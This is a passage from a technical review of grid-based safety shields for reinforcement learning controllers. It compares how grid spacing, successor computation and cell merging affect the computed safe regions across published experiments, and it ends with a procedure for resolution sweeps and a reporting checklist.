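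The games without neighbours' temperatures cannot succeed on any grid. In this model, 45% of each neighbour's temperature enters a room's next temperature. The second room's neighbours may vary by 5 °C and 3 °C, which can shift its next temperature by 3.6 °C, but its permitted range is only 3 °C wide. No heater setting chosen without information about the neighbours can guarantee that the room stays within that range.

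Meyer and colleagues also tried 20 rooms, each with a range of 19 to 21 °C. A single grid with ten intervals per room would have 10²⁰ cells. Solving the games with neighbours' temperatures took 3 seconds and kept the whole safe set. The games without them again kept none of it, but here the cause was the list of inputs. According to the model's equation, any heater setting between 0.33 and 0.37 keeps a room in range for the next step, whatever its neighbours do within their ranges. The five settings on the list evidently fall outside this interval. Adding one setting inside it would have been enough, even without the neighbours' temperatures.

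The combined shield never allows an input that a single game for the whole system would forbid, if the reachability method gives smaller enclosures for smaller sets. It may forbid some inputs that the single game allows. Splitting the system into parts also requires a safe set defined by a separate range for each part. A requirement that two vehicles stay 5 m apart can't be expressed this way if their positions belong to different parts.

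Requirements that several agents share need more coordination. Suppose two carts are approaching each other and will collide unless at least one brakes. A central shield can allow either cart to coast as long as the other brakes. If each cart receives only its own list of allowed actions from that shield, both lists include coasting, so the carts may both coast and collide.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) prevents this by ordering the agents. The user supplies a guarantee for each agent, and each shield may rely on the guarantees of agents earlier in the order. The paper's motivating example is a platoon of cars, which has a natural order. If two carts depend on each other, there is no such order, so one has to give a guarantee without relying on the other, for instance that it will always brake in time. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding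 for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes this restriction. Its method searches for sets of local obligations that together imply the shared requirement, then lets the agents learn which certified set earns the most reward.

### Storing the finished shield

A finished shield usually has large areas in which every cell allows the same actions. Brorholt and colleagues merge such cells with an algorithm called CAAP, which comes with Uppaal Coshy. It starts from one cell and extends it in one dimension at a time for as long as three conditions hold:

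- All cells in the new region allow the same actions.
- The region does not overlap a finished one.
- Whatever remains of any original region that it cuts into is still a rectangle.

When the region can grow no further, the algorithm fixes it and starts on another. It stores the result as a decision tree whose internal nodes each compare one state variable with a number. The algorithm is greedy, so a smaller tree may exist, but the tree allows exactly the same actions as the original table. Many other methods learn an approximate tree from the table, and that tree could allow an action that the shield forbids.

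| Shield | Cells | Regions after merging | Computing the shield | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 218 s | 53 s |
| Boost converter | 136,800 | 571 | 1,430 s | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 82 s | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |

Half of the ball's cells describe a ball that has already stopped. These cells are all unsafe and easy to merge, but excluding them, the reduction is still about 240-fold. At two bits per cell, the original table would take 358 kB, which is a lot for a small embedded controller.

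Merging does not reduce the computation needed for the shield, because the merging algorithm needs the allowed actions of every cell before it can start. It also does not recover safe behaviour that the grid has ruled out. But it works well with a change of coordinates. With energy in place of height, Uppaal Coshy computed the ball's shield in 5 seconds on 1,300 cells, again including those for a stopped ball, and merging reduced these to 79 regions.

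The table lists the remedies by the symptom that calls for them.

| Symptom | Remedy | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories or safe boundaries follow curves that cut across cells | Change the coordinates | Someone has to find a good transformation, and straight boundaries may become curved |
| A variable has no effect on safety | Leave it out of the grid | The shield may be unsound if the variable matters after all |
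| Only a few places need small cells | Use several layers and compute transitions on demand | The agent holds its input for longer in coarse cells |
| Simulations take up most of the time | Simulate overlapping coarse boxes and intersect the results | Successor sets may be slightly larger |
| The system only has to reach a target from a few starting states | Build ellipsoidal cells backwards from the target | The tree fixes the agent's inputs and covers few states |
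| Too many variables, in loosely connected parts | Solve one game per part and include the neighbours' variables | The shield is more cautious, and each part needs its own safe range |
| Several agents share one requirement | Give each agent a guarantee that others can rely on | The agents need an order, or someone has to search for suitable obligations |
| The shield works but is too large for the device | Merge cells that allow the same actions | The tool must first compute the full grid |

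## What published experiments show about resolution

Most experiments that vary the grid spacing report only whether the shield covers the system's starting state. *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, 2022) varies the spacing for a game small enough to check by hand. The player has to cover a distance of 1 before a clock reaches 1. A fast move covers at least 0.13 and takes at most 0.09 units of time. A slow move usually carries a smaller penalty, but it covers less distance and takes longer. A player who always moves fast is certain to win, because eight fast moves cover at least 1.04 and take at most 0.72 units of time.

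On a grid, the opponent can round each move's distance down to whole cells and its duration up. The table shows the result for the four spacings in the thesis.

| Spacing | Cells | Distance per fast move, at least | Time per fast move, at most | Moves needed | Clock at the finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 144 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 | 1.00 (lost) |
| 0.05 | 576 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 | 1.00 (lost) |
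| 0.02 | 3,600 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 0.005 | 57,600 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 8 | 0.72 |

This agrees with Brorholt, who found that as the grid gets finer, the starting state first has a safe action at a spacing of 0.02. Halving the spacing from 0.1 to 0.05 gains nothing for this strategy, because both grids round the two numbers to 0.10. At 0.005 both numbers are whole multiples of the spacing, so neither is rounded. The thesis's pictures of the four shields also show a difference that can't be seen from the starting state alone: the finest grid allows slow moves in a visibly larger area than the grid at 0.02.

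### Four larger models

In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues varied the grid spacing for a bouncing ball, a cruise control, an oil pump and a DC-DC converter. The first table shows the results for the ball, including those from the million-episode test with a random agent.

| Spacing | Cells | Successors | Starting state | Time | Random test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 900,000 | 2 sample points per dimension | won | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run |
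| 0.02 | 900,000 | 4 points | won | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.02 | 900,000 | 8 points | won | 4 min 2 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.02 | 900,000 | 16 points | won | 11 min 3 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.02 | 900,000 | JuliaReach | lost | not given | – |
| 0.01 | 3.6 million | 2 points | won | 16 min 49 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 3.6 million | 4 points | won | 19 min | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 3.6 million | 8 points | won | 27 min 21 s | no unsafe run |
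| 0.01 | 3.6 million | 16 points | won | 56 min 32 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 3.6 million | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | lost | 24 h 30 min | – |
| 0.01 | 3.6 million | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | won | 41 h 5 min | not needed |

At a spacing of 0.01, the JuliaReach shield is slightly more cautious than the sampled one, but the two largely agree. So with a fine enough time step, over-approximation made little difference to what the shield allows, but the over-approximation took 130 times as long to compute as sampling with four points per dimension. The ball's motion between bounces is linear, which favours JuliaReach, so the gap in computing time could be wider for other systems.

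With n sample points per dimension, the sampling times fit 100 + 2.2n² seconds at a grid spacing of 0.02 and about 1,000 + 9.4n² seconds at 0.01. The finer grid has four times as many cells, and simulating them (the n² term) took about four times as long. The rest of the work (the constant term), which includes solving the game, took ten times as long, perhaps because the deletion procedure needs more rounds on a finer grid.

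For the other three models, Brorholt and colleagues used only sampled successors.

| Model | Spacing | Cells | Points per dimension | Starting state | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 1 | 190,000 | 2 | lost | 1 min 50 s |
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 1.5 million | 2, 3, 4 | won | 13, 23, 36 min |
| Oil pump | 0.2 | 280,000 | 2 | lost | 3 min 7 s |
| Oil pump | 0.1 | 1.1 million | 2, 3, 4 | won | 32 min, 1 h 37 min, 5 h 23 min |
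| Converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | 2 | won | 41 s |
| Converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | 3, 4 | lost | 1 min 50 s, 3 min 30 s |
| Converter | 0.02 | 1.7 million | 2, 3, 4 | won | 4, 9, 18 min |
| Converter | 0.01 | 7.0 million | 2, 3, 4 | won | 16, 38, 79 min |

The cruise control and oil pump failures are better evidence about the effect of grid resolution than JuliaReach's failure on the ball. They occurred with sampled successors, so the coarse grids must have caused them.

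The converter appeared to succeed at a spacing of 0.05 with two sample points per dimension only because the sparse sample missed transitions. If the sample points include the cell's corners, as they do in Uppaal Coshy, sampling three or four points per dimension finds every successor that two points find, and possibly more.

The two-point shield still had no unsafe runs in its test, so such a result is poor evidence that the abstraction contains every transition. On a grid this coarse, the missing transitions may have mattered mainly because they would complete spurious paths, which a real converter never follows.

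Such a test is stronger when it runs more episodes. A million episodes without an accident show, with 99% confidence, that accidents happen in at most about 0.0005% of episodes. Brorholt and colleagues give this bound for these three models. For the ball they give 0.0001%, which would take about five million episodes without an accident.

### Resolution and successor method compared

Peper and colleagues report the share of truly safe cells that model checking can verify for the unicycle, the car in the valley and a linear system that spirals towards a point. All three have a fixed controller and a goal to reach, so the results are not about shields. Model checking verified a larger share when the grid had more cells per dimension, and sampled successors did better than boxes or polytopes.

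The table combines their results for coarse and fine grids.

| System and grid | Method | Successors per cell | Cells with a self-loop | Verified share | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 20² | Boxes | 4.26 | 65.7% | 8.1% | – |
| Car, 20² | Polytopes | 4.15 | 64.3% | 8.1% | – |
| Car, 100² | Boxes | 4.64 | 3.7% | 83.6% | 0.2 s |
| Car, 100² | Polytopes | 4.37 | 3.3% | 89.1% | 2.5 s |
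| Car, 100² | Sampling | 3.77 | 2.2% | 90.0% | 2.2 s |
| Unicycle, 20³ | Boxes | 8.90 | 28.0% | 9.4% | – |
| Unicycle, 20³ | Polytopes | 8.35 | 27.8% | 9.4% | – |
| Unicycle, 60³ | Boxes | 9.62 | 1.1% | 21.7% | 9 s |
| Unicycle, 60³ | Polytopes | 8.72 | 0.5% | 22.0% | 162 s |
| Unicycle, 60³ | Sampling | 6.68 | 0.1% | 27.1% | 43 s |
| Linear, 100² | Boxes | 4.07 | 0.3% | 93.1% | 0.1 s |
| Linear, 100² | Polytopes | 3.64 | 0.2% | 94.1% | 1.0 s |
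| Linear, 100² | Sampling | 3.27 | 0.2% | 94.2% | 0.8 s |

Tighter successor sets helped only once the grid was fine enough. On the coarse grids, using polytopes instead of boxes did not increase how much could be verified. For the car, refining the grid added 75 percentage points, and replacing boxes with sampling on the finer grid added six.

The number of successors per cell hardly changed with the grid, as expected without disturbances, so the finer grids did not succeed by having fewer successors. The share of cells with a self-loop, however, fell sharply as the grid became finer. Self-loops are harmless in a safety game, so a shield may gain much less from refinement than the car did.

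Peper and colleagues also tried splitting only some of the cells, using a program that finds spurious paths that break the requirement and splits the cells along them. With boxes, refining the car's coarse grid from 400 cells to about 6,500 took 77 minutes and raised the verified share to 43%. The uniform grid of 10,000 cells took 0.2 seconds to build and gave a verified share almost twice as high. On the linear system, nearly two hours of splitting raised the share from 93.1% to 94.5%. For systems this small, a uniformly finer grid is the better option to try first.

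For the unicycle with boxes, splitting lowered the verified share from 9.4% to 4.5% while nearly doubling the number of cells. The number of verified cells therefore seems to have stayed nearly constant. The abstraction didn't necessarily get worse, because the measure counts cells rather than volume, and splitting one large unverified cell into ten turns one failure into ten. Peper and colleagues describe the unicycle's result as essentially unchanged.

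The same measure can make a coarse grid look better than it is, because it includes only cells that lie entirely inside the truly safe region. Safe states in cells that cross the region's boundary are not counted as losses.

Small differences in these tables also call for some caution. The paper gives a verified share of 21.7% in one table and 19.2% in another for the same stated unicycle grid and the same boxes. That 2.5-point difference is larger than the 0.3 points gained by using polytopes.

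### When a finer grid loses everything

A finer grid can also give a much worse result. *Topological Fairness in Continuous-State Systems* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) compares its own grid-free method with an existing grid-based one. The task is to reach a target while avoiding unsafe states, under random disturbances. Both methods assume that the disturbances are fair, meaning that if an outcome is possible again and again, it will eventually happen.

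| Grid | Certified winning domain |
|---|---|
| 40 × 40 | empty |
| 45 × 45 | 97.6% |
| 50 × 50 | empty |
| 55 × 55 | 97.5% |

On the grids that fail, no cell fits inside the target, so the program has no cell to start from. An odd number of cells per dimension places a cell in the middle of the domain, while an even number places a grid line there. This would explain the alternation if the target is small and lies near the middle. The grid with 45 cells per dimension succeeds while those with 40 and 50 fail, so comparing only two grids can make refinement look either harmful or remarkably effective.

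The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), which compares verification tools on shared problems, contains an example of the same mistake. A vehicle with seven state variables has to reach a target. The grid has 157,500 cells, with five to seven along each dimension, and the vehicle has 25 possible inputs. Building the abstraction took 5.2 hours and computing a controller took another 25 hours, but the certified probability of reaching the target was zero because no cell lies wholly inside the target.

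A program can check this from the labels alone, before it computes any successors. For a safety task, the corresponding check is whether the safe cells still connect the places the agent has to visit. Neither example is a pure safety task, but shifting the cells can also open or close a narrow corridor in a safety task.

### What the experiments leave out

Whether the starting state is winning is a weak measure of a shield. A cart at rest in the middle of a 10 m track is in a winning state on every reasonable grid, no matter how much of the track the shield forbids. If the starting state is close to the edge of the safe region, a slightly better grid can change it from losing to winning.

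Few published experiments report the volume of the winning region on several grids. One exception is the heated building of Meyer and colleagues. With a single game for the whole building, 84% of the cells are winning with five intervals per room, 89% with ten and 91% with twenty. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* computes one region inside the true safe region and another outside it, on grids of 20 × 14 and 280 × 60 cells. The gap between the two limits how much of the safe region the grid can lose, even if the true region is unknown. For monotone systems, the paper also derives a grid spacing that keeps the error within any chosen bound.

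These experiments rarely vary the sampling period. The ball's player decides every 0.1 seconds on both 2023 grids. In the paper on Uppaal Coshy, Brorholt and colleagues let the time between decisions vary randomly between 0.05 and 0.1 seconds, and the shield changed slightly, but they did not combine this with different spacings. Because a shorter period can require smaller cells, the successful spacings apply only to the period used.

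Results for the same system are also hard to compare between papers. Uppaal Coshy produced a shield for the converter with 136,800 cells and three sample points per dimension, while the 2023 experiment failed with 310,000 cells and the same number of sample points. This may be because Uppaal Coshy, the newer tool, allows a different spacing in each dimension. Another possible reason is that it samples outcomes at random instead of covering them systematically, so it can miss a bad one.

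The number of successors can also depend on whether cells include all their edges. In the linear system of Peper and colleagues, the bounding box of a cell's image is 1.1 cells wide in both dimensions, and its edges always lie a whole number of tenths of a cell from a grid line. Such a box touches exactly four cells if the cells are half-open, but the largest successor set in their results has nine, as closed cells would give.

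Papers often leave out the grids that failed. Brorholt and colleagues mention that a coarser grid gives the ball a less permissive shield or none at all, but their table lists only one grid for each model. The savings that Brorholt and colleagues reported in 2024 for new coordinates depend on grid sizes chosen by eye, and someone else might choose different sizes.

None of these papers trains the same agent under shields that differ only in spacing, so how much reward an agent gains from a finer grid remains largely unmeasured. Brorholt trained agents under a shield with a spacing of 0.02 and suggested repeating the experiment with the more permissive shield at 0.005.

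### Running a resolution sweep

A builder can fill most of these gaps for a particular system by solving the game on several grids. The domain, safe set, inputs, sampling period and disturbance bound should stay the same. The reachability method and its settings should too, except in a repeat run to measure their effect. Each new grid should keep all the edges of the previous one, because otherwise a change in alignment can hide the effect of resolution.

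Before computing successors, the program should label the cells on every planned grid and report the volume of the safe ones. This takes little time and reveals any corridors the grid closes. It also separates the safe space lost to cut cells from the space lost in solving the game.

The table shows the cart results for different position cell sizes, with τ = 0.1 s and velocity cells of 0.1 m/s. The velocity cells stay fixed because they already match the braking. The last column gives the free track the shield requires before it allows a cart moving at just under 1 m/s to accelerate.

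| Position cells | Cells | Share of the domain won | Free track before accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 2,000 | 79.0% | 2.40 m |
| 10 cm | 4,000 | 86.8% | 1.40 m |
| 5 cm | 8,000 | 90.0% | 1.05 m |
| 2.5 cm | 16,000 | 91.7% | 0.85 m |
| Real cart | – | 93.3% | 0.71 m |

The builder should plot both quantities against the cell width. At 2.5 cm, the winning region is within two percentage points of the true safe region, but the shield still requires 20% more room than the cart needs before it lets the cart accelerate. For a system with many inputs, the share of state-input pairs that the shield allows is a convenient summary.

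Counting cells works when all cells on a grid have the same size. For layered grids or different coordinates, drawing one fixed set of random states and looking up all of them in every shield works better. With 100,000 states drawn uniformly from the domain, the error in the measured share is at most about 0.3 percentage points at 95% confidence.

Once the loss is proportional to the cell width h, the plot also predicts how much further refinement can add. If the winning share is V(h) = V(0) − ch, then

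$$V(h) - V(2h) = ch = V(0) - V(h).$$

All further halvings together would therefore gain about as much as the last one did. For the cart, the last halving added 1.7 points. The true remaining gain is 1.1 points if the velocity cells are left unchanged, so the rule slightly overestimates it. For the heated building, the last halving also added 1.7 points, which suggests a limit of 92% to 93%.

The rule needs at least two halvings in which the gain shrinks by about half. It would have misled the player in the random walk, where the first halving did not improve the rounding. A good check is to move the grid by half a cell and solve the game again. If the result changes by more than the gain from the last halving, alignment matters more than resolution, and the builder should adjust the offset before refining further.

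The builder should also solve the game with both sampled and over-approximated successors on at least one grid. If the two winning regions differ by more than halving the cell size again is likely to add, it is better to work on the successor sets than to refine the grid.

The builder can stop the sweep when the predicted remaining gain is too small to matter for the agent's task, or when the next grid would not fit in memory. If the winning region is empty on every grid, the builder can solve the optimistic game, in which the agent also chooses the successor, to check whether any controller exists. After the sweep, the builder can repeat the last two grids with half the sampling period and matched cells.

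The coarse runs add little to the total running time. For the ball with four sample points per dimension, the run at a spacing of 0.02 took 12% as long as the one at 0.01.

Whoever publishes or delivers a shield should state:

- the domain, the spacing and offset in each dimension, and how the program treats cell edges and states outside the grid
- the sampling period, the list of inputs and the assumed disturbances
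- the method for computing successors with all its settings, and whether it can miss any
- the share of states won and of state-input pairs allowed, on the final grid and the next coarser one, with the set of states to which each percentage refers
- the grids that failed
- the time for computing successors, the time for solving the game, and the peak memory
- for a shield that relies on testing, the agent, the starting states, the number and length of the episodes, and the resulting bound on accidents
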